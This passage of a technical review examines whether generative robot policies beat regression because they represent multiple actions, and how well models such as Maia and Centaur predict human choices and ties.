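A third test removed variety from the demonstrations. Pan and colleagues trained a flow policy on human data, fixed its noise at zero so that it always did the same thing in the same state, and recorded its successful runs as a new set of demonstrations. They then trained new policies on these recordings. Averaged over the three networks, success changed as follows:

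| Demonstrations | Flow | Regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human data | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Deterministic expert | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

A gap remains even when the expert never varies, so ties between optimal actions cannot explain all of it. Pan and colleagues accept that hidden variety in the human data may explain part of it. That part could be large, because 12 of the 20 points disappeared. However, the new demonstrations differ from the human ones in other ways too. They come from a neural network, whose behaviour may be easier for another network to copy.

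A further experiment on Tool-Hang, with smaller networks, makes ties look less important. The researchers also made the recorded policy pause now and then, which pairs similar states with different actions. If such conflicts gave flow its advantage, the pauses should have widened its lead over regression. Averaged over the three networks, using the best score for each, that lead was 25 points on the human data, 17 on the deterministic data and 13 on the data with pauses.

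If generative policies capture the range of human behaviour, they should complete the Kitchen chores in more orders than regression policies do. In their last test, Pan and colleagues ran each policy 1,000 times and counted the orders. The orders varied about as much with regression as with flow, and fixing flow's noise at zero instead of drawing it at random made little difference.

A regression policy can vary its order between runs because the states differ. As with the clone of the coin-tosser, totals over many runs cannot show whether the policy chooses at random or follows a complicated fixed rule.

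### Switching sharply instead of choosing

Pan and colleagues attribute these results to the demonstrations covering few of the possible states. If an observation consists of 20 numbers and we record only whether each is high or low, there are already about a million combinations, and Kitchen has 566 demonstrations. Two recordings therefore rarely show conflicting actions in nearly the same state, even if the demonstrators would have been happy to act differently.

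With so few conflicts, a model can fit the data by switching sharply between actions as the state changes. To measure how sharply, the researchers took 100 of the most ambiguous states in each task, nudged the robot's action slightly in 64 random ways, and divided the size of the change in the policy's next action by the size of the nudge. The figures below average the largest ratio from each state for policies that received exact positions.

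| Task | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Kitchen | 14.07 | 12.43 |
| Tool-Hang | 1.71 | 1.41 |

In Kitchen, a small nudge could change the next action by more than ten times as much, which fits sharp switching. But regression switched at least as sharply as flow in all three tasks, so sharper switching does not explain flow's advantage. Pan and colleagues support this with a proof that if the actions for each state form a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a flow policy can be at most about 1.4 times as sensitive to the state as its velocity network, however many steps it takes.

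Push-T fits the account less well, because neither policy amplified the nudges and all the sampled paths went round one side. That looks more like a policy that has lost one of two options than one that switches between them.

### Two steps without a distribution

If representing several actions doesn't explain why flow policies do better on precise tasks, something else must. Pan and colleagues separated three ingredients of a flow policy: fitting a distribution, adding noise during training, and computing the action in several steps, each with a training target. They then built the minimal iterative policy (MIP), which keeps only the last two.

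MIP is a network π(s, x, t) that receives the state s, a draft action x and a number t that indicates which step it is on. For a recorded action a and noise z from a standard bell curve, its loss is

$$\big\|\pi(s,0,0)-a\big\|^2+\big\|\pi(s,\;0.9a+0.1z,\;0.9)-a\big\|^2.$$

The first term is ordinary regression. The second trains the network to recover the recorded action from a slightly noisy copy. To act, the policy makes a first guess and then refines it, with no noise at all:

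$$\hat a_0=\pi(s,0,0),\qquad \hat a=\pi(s,\;0.9\,\hat a_0,\;0.9).$$

The policy always takes the same action in a given state, so it cannot represent a 70–30 split between two actions. It still matched the flow policy across the benchmarks, using two passes through the network instead of nine. On Tool-Hang, its best score was 92%, compared with 86% for the flow policy. On the longest LIBERO tasks, it scored 82.2%, the flow policy scored 81.6%, and the better of two regression policies scored 78.0%.

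Removing either ingredient removed the benefit. On Tool-Hang, averaged over the three networks, the results were:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Noise in training, one step | 54% |
| Two steps, no noise | 54% |
| Two steps with noise, but no target for the first step | 42% |
| MIP: two steps with noise, and a target for both | 80% |

Regression, flow and MIP had about the same error on held-out demonstrations, so the benefit doesn't appear there. Pan and colleagues found a difference when they pushed the robot slightly off the demonstrated paths. They compared each predicted action with combinations of the actions that experts had taken in the nearest recorded states. MIP and flow stayed closer to those combinations than regression did. This could matter in a task like hanging a tool, where an error can be harmless in one direction but knock the tool against its stand in another. The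 researchers acknowledge that they have not explained why two noisy steps have this effect.

Two later papers also predict actions without modelling a distribution. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) presents a regression policy that needs only one pass. Over ten of the same tasks, its best checkpoints averaged 91.3%, compared with 91.5% for MIP. The MIP scores come from Pan and colleagues' tables, not from new runs. *JEPA Policy* (2026) starts from the same finding and trains a network to predict the expert's action together with a summary of what the robot will observe next.

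Regression still fails when the demonstrations contain conflicting actions for the same state. In Pan and colleagues' own toy example, where an expert behaves in two ways in one state, generative policies learn both behaviors, while regression predicts an action between them. MIP does not reliably avoid this problem either. In the crate example, if the demonstrations split evenly between left and right, its first prediction is 0. The second step then starts exactly between the two modes, where the best prediction is again 0.

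With a 70–30 split, the first guess is 0.4, so the second step receives 0.36. The noisy copies of left passes centre on 0.9 and those of right passes on −0.9. Since 0.36 is nearer to 0.9, a perfectly trained second step would output +1 and pass on the left. But 0.36 is more than five standard deviations from either centre, so a real network would have been trained on almost no similar inputs, and its output is hard to predict.

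### Choices that disappear in training

In two of their tests, Pan and colleagues looked for clusters among actions sampled from a trained policy and averaged such samples. These tests show that the policy had one mode in the states tested, but the demonstrations may have had more, because training can lose a mode that the data contain.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, showed that diffusion policies can strongly prefer one of two equally good actions even when the training data are evenly split between them. In the block-pushing task Push-T, they placed the block exactly half a turn from its target, so that turning it clockwise and anticlockwise were equally good. They guaranteed an even split by pairing every demonstration with its mirror image in every training batch. They then trained ten standard diffusion policies from different random starting points.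 The policies turned the block in their preferred direction in an average of 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten used only one direction in all 50 of their test runs. The preferred direction differed between policies, so the task itself did not favour either direction.

The researchers also computed the ideal noise-removal step directly from the demonstrations, without training a network. With the same number of steps, this method produced both directions about equally often. From 256 noise values, it reached 174 different demonstrated movements, while the trained policies reached 2.6 on average. The trained policies' lack of variety therefore does not come from the mathematics of diffusion.

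Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the random pairing of noise with actions. At the crate, a noisy action near zero may have come from a left pass or a right pass, so the network has to learn a response that stays neutral at first and then separates sharply. If the separation it learns is too weak, a small accidental bias towards one side can send nearly every sample to that side.

Their remedy changes only how noise samples are paired with recorded actions. After a short period of ordinary training, they pair the samples and actions in each batch to minimize the total distance within pairs. Left passes then tend to be paired with one region of noise and right passes with another, without any labeling. In Push-T, the less common direction rose from 2.4% of runs to 35%.

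This result weakens one part of Pan and colleagues' case, because it suggests that a single cluster of sampled actions is poor evidence that people had no choice. It also conflicts with Chi and colleagues' earlier demonstration, in which a diffusion policy went round the block on both sides about equally often. Whether a diffusion policy keeps both modes therefore seems to depend on details of the task and the training. The result strengthens another part of Pan and colleagues' case, because losing a direction did not harm performance. The one-sided policies covered 95.2% of the target area and the more balanced ones 95.4%.

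Bringing back a lost option can lower the success rate. In a task with four equally good ways to rotate an object, a policy with standard training never used one of them and succeeded 87% of the time. A policy trained with the new pairing used all four, but its success rate fell to 73%, partly because the recovered option worked in only 40% of attempts. In two tests on a humanoid robot, the robot began to use both hands equally, but success fell from 75% to 60% in one task and from 100% to 90% in the other. Each test used a single trained policy and few trials.

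Zhang and colleagues had balanced data and lost a mode anyway. Thin data can have the same result, as Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, found when they tested Pan and colleagues' explanation under controlled conditions. They built an artificial expert with four equally likely kinds of action in every state. Each state consisted of 16 numbers, only one of which mattered, much as most of a camera image is irrelevant to a driver. They kept the total at 1,000 recordings but changed how many came from the same state:

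| Different states | Recordings per state | What the policy did in those states |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Repeated the single recorded action |
| 100 | 10 | Produced several kinds of action |
| 10 | 100 | Produced all four kinds about equally often |

Drawing 100 actions instead of 10 from the policy in the first row revealed hardly any of the missing kinds. The expert was the same in all three rows, so we can infer little from a policy with one mode about whether its expert had a choice. With 100,000 recordings, one recording per state was enough to learn the expert's distribution, because the network began to generalise between neighbouring states instead of memorising each one. This fits Pan and colleagues' view that the benchmarks show single modes because their data are sparse.

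It also suggests collecting better data by bringing the expert back to the same crate several times. Chew Chia and colleagues tried this with a planning program that unloads four boxes from a simulated truck. At a random tenth of the moments in each run, they had the program generate ten plans from the same state. They trained one policy on this data and another on the same number of examples recorded in the ordinary way. In one test state with four possible grasps, ten samples from the first policy included three of the grasps, while ten from the second all approached the same one.

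The method needs an expert that can answer repeatedly from the same state, such as a planner, or a person working in a simulator that can be reset. It cannot recover the missing alternatives from an existing log. In the truck task, collecting the data also took about 30 times as much computation.

### Tasks built to contain several routes

Most of the evidence that a model needs to represent several actions comes from tasks that researchers designed to allow several. The clearest example is D3IL, a benchmark of human demonstrations published in 2024. In its Avoiding task, a robot has to get past a group of obstacles to reach a goal, and the demonstrations take many different routes. In other D3IL tasks, the robot can push or sort blocks in any order.

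Zhai and Hao (2025) used D3IL to test variational flow matching policy (VFP), which adds a latent variable to a flow policy. The latent variable selects a route, so the flow only has to generate the movement. As in ACT, an encoder infers the latent variable from the recorded action during training. ACT's prior is the same bell curve in every state, but VFP trains a second network to produce suitable values from the state. Its prior can therefore include two options before the crate and only one after it.

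Two further parts of the method keep the routes separate. The flow model consists of several smaller networks, and the latent variable determines which one produces the action. The training loss also compares a batch of the policy's actions with a batch of demonstrated ones. It finds the cheapest way to pair them up, where the cost of a pair is

$$\|a-a'\|^2+\lambda\,\|s-s'\|^2,$$

and penalises the total. If the demonstrations include right passes and the policy produces only left ones, some pairs will be expensive. The second term lets the method compare actions from similar states, since identical ones almost never occur.

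Zhai and Hao compared their method with Diffusion Policy and with FlowPolicy, a flow method designed to produce an action in a single step:

| D3IL task | FlowPolicy | Diffusion Policy | VFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | 2% | 89% | 91% |
| Pushing | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| Sorting four blocks | 14% | 30% | 45% |

FlowPolicy often drove straight into the obstacles in the Avoiding task, just as a policy that averages left and right would hit the crate. So averaging fails badly on some human demonstrations. VFP's advantage over FlowPolicy was much smaller on 37 tasks from two other benchmarks, where the demonstrations offer fewer distinct routes. Average success on those tasks was 72.8% for VFP and 70.0% for FlowPolicy.

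Zhai and Hao correctly note that ordinary flow matching can at best predict an average velocity and that part of its error can never be removed, but their conclusion that it cannot handle several modes doesn't follow. In the flow-matching example at the crate, the exact average velocity usually led to a clean pass in four steps and always to a collision in one. The failure in Avoiding may therefore reflect FlowPolicy's single step more than flow matching in general. Diffusion Policy has no latent variable for the route, yet with several steps it did almost as well as VFP. VFP's advantage is that it is about four times as fast. The comparison leaves out plain regression, so it does not measure how badly a regression policy with a modern network would do.

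Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, take up the possibility that a robot faces a real choice at only a few moments in a task. Their policy starts from a mixture of its recent actions and random noise,

$$a_0=(1-w)\,a_{\text{recent}}+w\,\varepsilon,$$

and a flow model turns this into the next sequence of actions. A small network sets the weight w, from 0 to 1, separately for each dimension of the action. Before the crate, the steering weight should be high, so that different noise can lead to different sides. Once the car has committed to the left, the weight should fall, because its recent steering already indicates what to do next.

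Nobody labels the moments of choice, so for each recording the training program finds others with similar recent actions and measures how much their next actions differ. It penalises the policy if its starting points vary less than that, while the rest of the loss tends to lower the weight. This criterion detects variety of any kind, so it would also add noise where drivers differ because they make errors or react to a lorry outside the picture.

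Jia and colleagues tested MARS on eight simulated tasks and four real ones. In one simulated task, a vehicle can cross a junction safely by slowing down or by speeding up, but a medium speed is dangerous. For a real robot picking up a mug, they recorded 100 grasps by the rim and 100 by the handle, from the same starting positions. They compared MARS with A2A, a deterministic method that starts from recent actions without noise. In the simulated tasks with several good options, A2A was erratic and sometimes failed completely, and on the real robots it always chose the same option.

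MARS kept about as much variety as ordinary flow matching. On the real tasks, it raised average success by 16.67% and cut the time to compute an action from about 28 milliseconds to 5. The mug task had only ten trials per policy, so the gain in success is less certain than the gain in speed. Flow matching drifted towards a single option when demonstrations were few or training went on too long, as Zhang and colleagues and Chew Chia and colleagues found with diffusion.

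A2A differs from both plain regression and Pan and colleagues' two-step policy. Testing the two-step policy on Avoiding, or on the junction with two safe speeds, would be more informative than running the standard benchmarks again. The experiments with VFP and MARS show that a policy can fail when the demonstrations contain a clear fork. But the researchers chose or recorded those demonstrations to contain forks, so the experiments cannot show how often forks occur in ordinary robot data.

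### What a second option is good for

Most of these studies score a policy by whether it completes the task. A robot that always takes the mug by its handle therefore loses no points, even if the demonstrators took it by the rim half the time. *Physical AI* recommends measuring success separately for each strategy and checking whether the robot keeps to one strategy within a run.

A second option becomes useful when the first is blocked. Suppose a program draws ten actions from a policy, checks each in a simulator and carries out the best one. If a fallen branch blocks the left side of the crate and the policy always goes left, all ten actions fail. If the policy goes right 30% of the time, the chance that all ten go left is about 3%.

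Chew Chia and colleagues tested this kind of search in the truck task. The policy trained on repeated plans from the same state unloaded the boxes faster and more reliably than the policy trained on ordinary recordings, even when the ordinary policy could draw 100 candidates instead of 10. They also used the search results as new training data over several rounds. The repeated-plan policy became faster, while the ordinary policy succeeded more often but gained little speed, because a search among near-identical candidates seldom finds a better one.

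Adding variety after the demonstrations were recorded was a poor substitute for variety in the demonstrations themselves. One method perturbed the policy's view of the scene when it acted, and the search found working but slow solutions. Another added noise to the recorded actions, which made the policy succeed less often when it acted without a search. Random disturbances make actions differ, but they rarely turn a grasp of one box into a good grasp of another.

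Pan and colleagues' conclusion is narrower than their paper's title suggests. In the ICLR 2026 version, they write that fitting the distribution is "less salient than commonly believed", and their evidence supports this for success on the benchmarks they tested. The only generative policies they studied were flow policies. They also leave open how much variety appears when one model learns many tasks, and whether their two-step method would work as well in large-scale pre-training or as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Chew Chia and colleagues also do not know whether the largest robot models have enough data to learn an expert's alternatives from ordinary recordings.

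## Whether learned models choose as people do

A robot can complete a task and still choose quite different actions from the people who demonstrated it. This difference is hard to measure when several actions are equally good, because even a perfect model of an indifferent person will often predict an action the person didn't choose.

### The best possible score on a tie

Suppose a driver tosses a fair coin at every crate. Whichever side a model predicts, it is right half the time on average, so no model can exceed 50% accuracy. If the model gives the left a probability of $q$, its average log loss is

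$$-\tfrac12\ln q-\tfrac12\ln(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q=1/2$, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693. A model that gives 99% to the left has the same accuracy, but its log loss is about 2.31. With $k$ equally likely actions, the highest possible accuracy is $1/k$ and the lowest possible log loss is $\ln k$.

If only some states are ties, the limits shift in proportion to the share of tied states. When 20% of states are fair two-way ties and the rest are fully predictable, the best possible accuracy is 90% and the lowest log loss is about 0.14.

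These limits depend on what information the model is given. If half of all drivers always pass on the left and half always pass on the right, a model that isn't told who is driving cannot exceed 50% accuracy, while one that is can reach 100%. A low score may therefore mean that people choose at random, or only that the model lacks information that determines the choice.

Some researchers report a further measure, expected accuracy, which is the average probability that a model gave to the action the person took. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, use it alongside ordinary accuracy for a chess model that follows written instructions. It sounds like a test of probabilities, but it rewards overconfidence. For the driver who goes left 70% of the time, three models score as follows:

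| Model's probability of left | Accuracy of its top choice | Expected accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 58.0% | 0.611 |
| 90% | 70% | 66.0% | 0.765 |
| 99% | 70% | 69.6% | 1.389 |

Only log loss favours the model with the correct probabilities. On a fair tie, every model has an expected accuracy of 50%, so accuracy cannot reveal errors in a model's probabilities.

### Calibration and variety

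A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, drivers should go left at about 70% of the crates where the model gives left a probability of 70%. The clone that memorised the coin-tosser's choices is badly calibrated because it gives one side a probability of 100% at every crate but is right at only half of them.

A model can pass the check and still be wrong about individual states, because errors in different states can cancel out. Suppose a driver goes left 90% of the time at half the crates and 50% of the time at the other half. A model that predicts 70% everywhere is perfectly calibrated but wrong at every crate, since it underestimates the driver's strong habit at the first half and predicts a preference at the second half where there is none. Its log loss is 0.611, compared with 0.509 for a model with the right probability for each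 crate.

Variety can mislead in the same way. The entropy $H$ of the actions over a whole route splits into two parts:

$$H(A)=H(A\mid S)+I(A;S).$$

The first part, $H(A\mid S)$, is the average variety within a single state. The second, $I(A;S)$, is the variety that comes from doing different things in different states. For the coin-tosser and the clone that memorised her choices, the figures are:

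| | Whole route | Within a state | Between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tosser | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Memorising clone | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Only the split tells the two apart, and measuring it requires several choices from the same state, which most logs do not contain.

### Asking the same person again

To test whether a model handles ties as a person does, a researcher could put one person in the same state many times, ask separately which actions that person finds acceptable, and then compare how often that person chooses each action with the model's probabilities for that state. A driving simulator would work, since it can repeat the same situation exactly.

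The number of repeats depends on how small a difference matters. To tell a 70–30 habit from a fair coin with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the habit, the researcher needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}}{0.7-0.5}\right)^2\approx 47$$

repeats. A 60–40 habit would take about 194. But six are enough to tell a driver who always goes left from a coin-tosser, because a fair coin lands the same way six times running only about 3% of the time.

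Suppose the driver goes left on 33 of 47 passes and says that either side is fine. The three views of what a learner should take from her then lead to different predictions. A model that learned her frequencies should go left about 70% of the time. A model that learned the acceptable set can go left with any probability, as long as it never hits the crate. A model that assigns both sides equal value, as she reports, and applies the Boltzmann rule should go left half the time. If an engineer instead fits the Boltzmann rule to her choices, the model will match the 70–30 split, but only by assigning the left a higher value, which contradicts her report.

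Asking the expert which actions are acceptable is as important as having her repeat the choice. If she says that only the left is acceptable, her 14 passes on the right were mistakes. A model that goes right 30% of the time would then still predict her well, but it would not drive the way she wants to.

People may notice the repeats and vary their answers on purpose, as many did in Agranov and Ortoleva's lottery experiments, so the researcher should space the repeats out among other tasks. A design with fewer repeats puts many people in the same state just twice. If each person chooses left or right with equal probability, about half will repeat their first choice, whereas everyone will repeat it if half the people always go left and half always go right. Both groups split 50–50 overall, so one choice per person could not distinguish them.

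The studies below give a good idea of how well models predict people on average. A few come close to doing one part of the test, but none combines all three.

### Predicting chess moves

Chess offers far more recorded human choices than robotics does. In 2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* introduced Maia, a set of neural networks, each trained to predict the moves of players at one skill level. Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when a network trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of weaker players rated 1100. That equaled the highest accuracy that any version of the strong chess engines Stockfish and Leela reached at any human level. Maia's predictions got worse when it searched ahead, although searching ahead makes an engine play better.

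*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single model that takes both players' ratings into account. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues introduced its successor, Maia-3, in *Chessformer* (2026). They trained it on fast online games played between January 2023 and July 2025, then tested it on 884,049 positions from 2022 games. They counted a prediction as correct if the model's top move matched the player's.

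| Model | Correct moves |
|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, which treats a game as a sequence of words | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

*Matilda* (2026), which builds on Maia-3, calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves.

This test measures average prediction accuracy and shows little about ties. The 43% of moves that Maia-3 missed could include ties, blunders, personal styles and patterns that a better model would find. If a share $f$ of the positions were fair two-way ties, no model could score above $1-f/2$. A score of 57.1% therefore shows only that at most about 86% of the positions were such ties. Monroe and colleagues say that the highest possible accuracy on a separate task, predicting a chess engine's moves, is well under 100%, partly because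 some positions have several best moves. They do not estimate how many human moves are made in such positions.

Chess also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a tie. With perfect play, every position is a win, a draw or a loss, so all moves that keep a draw are equally good by that standard. Many of these moves lead to positions that a human player would find miserable to defend. An engine's evaluation therefore cannot replace asking players which moves they would accept.

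Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicts moves substantially better when it is given the seven previous positions as well as the current one. Earlier positions affect which move a person makes, because players follow plans, but they do not affect which moves are best, apart from a few details such as whether a player may still castle. The improvement is what we would expect if a plan often settles the choice between moves of similar value. But earlier positions also reveal how well someone is playing, so tie-breaking need not be the whole explanation.

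Models of individual players suggest that some of the apparent randomness is personal habit. According to *Matilda*'s review of earlier work, fine-tuning Maia on one person's games raised its accuracy for that person by 4 to 5 percentage points, but required at least 5,000 games. With around 1,000 games, the ordinary Maia was often better. A newer method, Maia4All, can predict an individual's moves from about 20 games by starting from similar players. Either a steady preference for one of two good moves or a characteristic weakness would produce such gains.

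The standard chess test leaves out the positions that would be most useful for studying ties. Its designers removed the first ten moves of each game because models can easily memorise them, but the positions in those moves are also the ones that a player meets repeatedly. Siu and Istead's collection holds about 5.2 billion online games, so many players must have reached the same early position hundreds of times. A researcher could use an engine to find positions with two nearly equal moves and compare each player's record there with a model's probabilities. This would need no new data, but it would be an imperfect test of repeated choice because players sometimes vary their openings to surprise an opponent.

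Another useful benchmark is how well people predict each other. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), participants watched part of a match in an unfamiliar game and suggested what a player would do next. Their pooled suggestions gave the move actually played about as much probability as a computer model of a novice did. Comparing whole distributions is an improvement on comparing only top choices. But the distribution comes from many watchers, and the player moved only once in each situation, so the comparison cannot show whether that player would have moved differently the next time.

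### Centaur and its critics

The broadest attempt to predict human choices is Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). It is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, fine-tuned on 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. The training loss included only the words that recorded a participant's response, so it is the same loss as in behaviour cloning.

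Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur thus gave the participant's actual response a typical probability of about 64%, while Llama gave it about 56% and the psychologists' models about 57%.

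The average log loss does not show how Centaur treats ties. Suppose one trial in five is a fair tie. A model with a log loss of 0.693 on the ties and 0.377 on the other trials averages 0.44. A model that wrongly gives one tied option 90% has a loss of 1.204 on the ties, but it also averages 0.44 if its loss on the other trials is 0.249. Researchers would have to report the tied trials separately to tell these models apart.

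Centaur's input also includes every choice the participant has made so far in the experiment. This helps predict how the participant breaks ties, since someone who has picked the left-hand option ten times out of habit will probably pick it again. It also makes it easier for a model to score well without learning how the task works. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that usually repeats the last choice. The model predicts a person's next move fairly well, except when the person switches. When it runs on its own choices instead of a person's, it tends to pick the same option indefinitely.

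Namazova and colleagues therefore tested Centaur both ways. In one task, the player chooses between two gambling machines, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20%. After 50 trials, the odds swap without warning. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's next choice better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some of its 32 runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to pick at random.

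Always picking the same option is a failure here because one machine was better after the swap. If the machines were equally good, it would not be a failure, since an indifferent person may do the same. The true tie in this task comes at the first choice, when the player knows nothing about either machine. Comparing Centaur's probabilities with people's choices on that trial would be a simple test of tie-breaking, but the scores reported above are averages over all trials.

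Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, with better results. In a similar gambling task with a varying number of choices, it earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. In another task, its simulated players showed the same range of learning styles as real participants. This variety between simulated players does not show that one of them, facing the same choice twice, would vary as a real person does. Namazova and colleagues also used the first of these tasks, and found that Centaur did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left. The two teams compared different statistics, which may explain part of the disagreement.

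Other critics doubt that Centaur understands its tasks. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, question whether it follows instructions. According to Neuroscience News, they think it probably learned patterns in the answers. A researcher could test this for ties with Savage's small bonus, by keeping a participant's earlier choices in the text but raising the payment for the option she usually passes over. A model that had only learned to continue her habit would not change its prediction.

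*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a further objection, that matching people's behaviour is not enough to show that a system thinks like them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. This objection matters a great deal for psychology, but an oncoming car that has to forecast which side a driver will take needs only the right probabilities.

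### A tie-breaker that was really a value

One part of Binz and colleagues' work directly concerns tie-breaking. In an existing experiment, people chose between two products, each with a positive or negative rating from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices. The proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if the numbers are equal, follow the most reliable expert.

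Binz and colleagues turned this into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model did not. In all the cases they inspected, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. People therefore used the reliable expert's opinion even when the numbers were unequal, not only to break ties. A model that combined both considerations fitted the data about as well as Centaur.

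The same check would work at the crate. A driver who goes left only to break ties should go right when that is clearly better. If she still goes left when going right would save a few seconds, she places some value on going left. Her choices when both sides are equally good cannot alone distinguish these two explanations.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, extended this type of experiment and came closer to measuring choice frequencies. They had language models propose theories of how people choose between products, and tested the theories on choices simulated by Centaur. Each simulated participant made about 96 choices, with pairs repeated when there were few enough of them. They scored each theory by how closely it matched the share of choices going to each product in a pair.

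The theories were then compared with real people's choices in ten other experiments. The best theory found with Centaur had a mean squared error of 0.021, or a typical error of about 14 percentage points in the share. Two classic theories were off by about 33 and 40 points. Theories developed directly from the human data were off by about 13 points.

This is good evidence that Centaur captures what makes people prefer one product to another, but it does not test ties. All the theories turn scores into choices with a version of the Boltzmann rule, so they give products with equal scores equal probabilities by assumption. The researchers also shuffled the option labels for each simulated participant, which is sensible for studying values but averages away any habit of picking, say, the option called A. Finally, an error of 14 points is large enough to hide the difference between choosing two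 options equally often and choosing one of them 64% of the time.

### An early attempt to match whole distributions

Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, set out to reproduce the full range of human actions, whereas most work on behavioural cloning judged a policy by its reward. In their simplest example, an arcade claw hangs over several toys, and every point inside a toy is an equally good choice. A program chose among these points at random, and the researchers used only seven pictures, so each picture appeared with many different choices.

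Each model's distribution could be compared with the true one, picture by picture. The diffusion model reproduced the expert's choices among separate toys, while a regression policy aimed between the toys and a policy that chose each coordinate independently sometimes missed them. This is a proper test of variety within a state. But the expert was a program designed to choose evenly, so the example shows that a model can learn such a distribution and doesn't show that people choose this way.

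The human data came from the simulated kitchen with 566 demonstrations. Pearce and colleagues compared which task came first in the demonstrations and in 300 runs of a basic diffusion policy:

| First task | People | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 58.3% | 62.3% |
| Kettle | 31.6% | 29.7% |
| Bottom burner | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Other or failure | 0% | 0.7% |

The match is close, and sampling error could account for most of the differences. It is weak evidence about indifference, though, because the four tasks in each demonstration were predetermined. The people were probably following instructions that the policy was not given, and the policy learned how often each instruction came up. This is more like the hidden lorry in the crate example than the coin toss.

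Changing how a policy draws its actions can also change how often it makes each choice, without any new training. Pearce and colleagues tried guidance, a technique from image generation that favours actions distinctive of the current observation. At the strongest setting, the same policy started with the bottom burner in 25% of runs instead of 7%. Another technique drew several actions and kept the one with the most others nearby. With a medium-sized network, the policy then completed more tasks, but its mix of task orders moved further from that of the demonstrations. With a larger network, the mix hardly changed.

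Their last experiment used 45,000 recorded moments from one skilled player of the shooting game Counter-Strike, which removes differences between people. The researchers measured the average distance the model's actions would have to shift for their distribution to match the player's. For two-second sequences, this distance was 44 for the best diffusion policy, 49 for a regression policy, and 0.4 for the human baseline. The diffusion policy was a little closer to the player, but both policies were very far away. The comparison pools actions from the whole game, so it cannot show whether the policy varied its choices in the same situations where the player did.

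### When a partner has to guess the same way

A driver alone on the road can break ties however she likes, but how she breaks them matters once someone else has to act on a guess about what she will do. Suppose two people share a narrow ring-shaped corridor and can move freely only if both walk in the same direction. If one walks clockwise with probability $p$, the other succeeds with probability $p$ by walking clockwise and $1-p$ by walking anticlockwise. The two directions are equally good only if $p$ is one half.

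A partner who waits to see which way the first person goes can match her nearly every time. Copying her frequencies is not the best response either, because a partner who independently walks clockwise 70% of the time, as she does, matches her in only 58% of cases.

Researchers study this problem with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for delivering soup. One kitchen, Coordination Ring, has such a corridor. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained some agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. These agents usually settled on one direction for each part of the task. People had no such preference, so agents and people kept colliding until the person gave way.

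Carroll and colleagues also cloned human players from about 16 recorded games per kitchen and trained another agent to work with the clone. This agent tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions, but kept to the shorter path when fetching soup. In a study with 60 people, it scored higher than the self-play agents in three of five kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the other two. The researchers call their explanation of the collisions speculation, and they did not measure whether the two directions were equally good. The scores therefore show that a model of people helps, but not how much of the benefit came from ties between equally good actions.

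The clones also had trouble breaking ties. They sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, each making the same move every time. The researchers solved this by making a clone take a random action after being stuck for three steps. When two agents follow the same fixed rule in mirror-image positions, randomness may be the only way for one of them to step aside.

Human players seem to bring conventions with them. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played Coordination Ring with an agent trained on several conventions. Of 5,000 situations the agent met, 2,349 fitted one particular convention with a probability above 50%. So in nearly half of them, the likely convention was fairly clear from the play, and a partner could have used it.

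However, ties may not be the main reason that agents fail with new partners. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a wider range of situations, including ones that might arise with an unfamiliar partner. They concluded that most failures in Overcooked come from agents meeting situations they have never seen, not from difficult coordination problems. An agent that has never found its path blocked may push forward because it never learned to do anything else. Gessler and colleagues consider the original game unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers and built a new version with harder problems.

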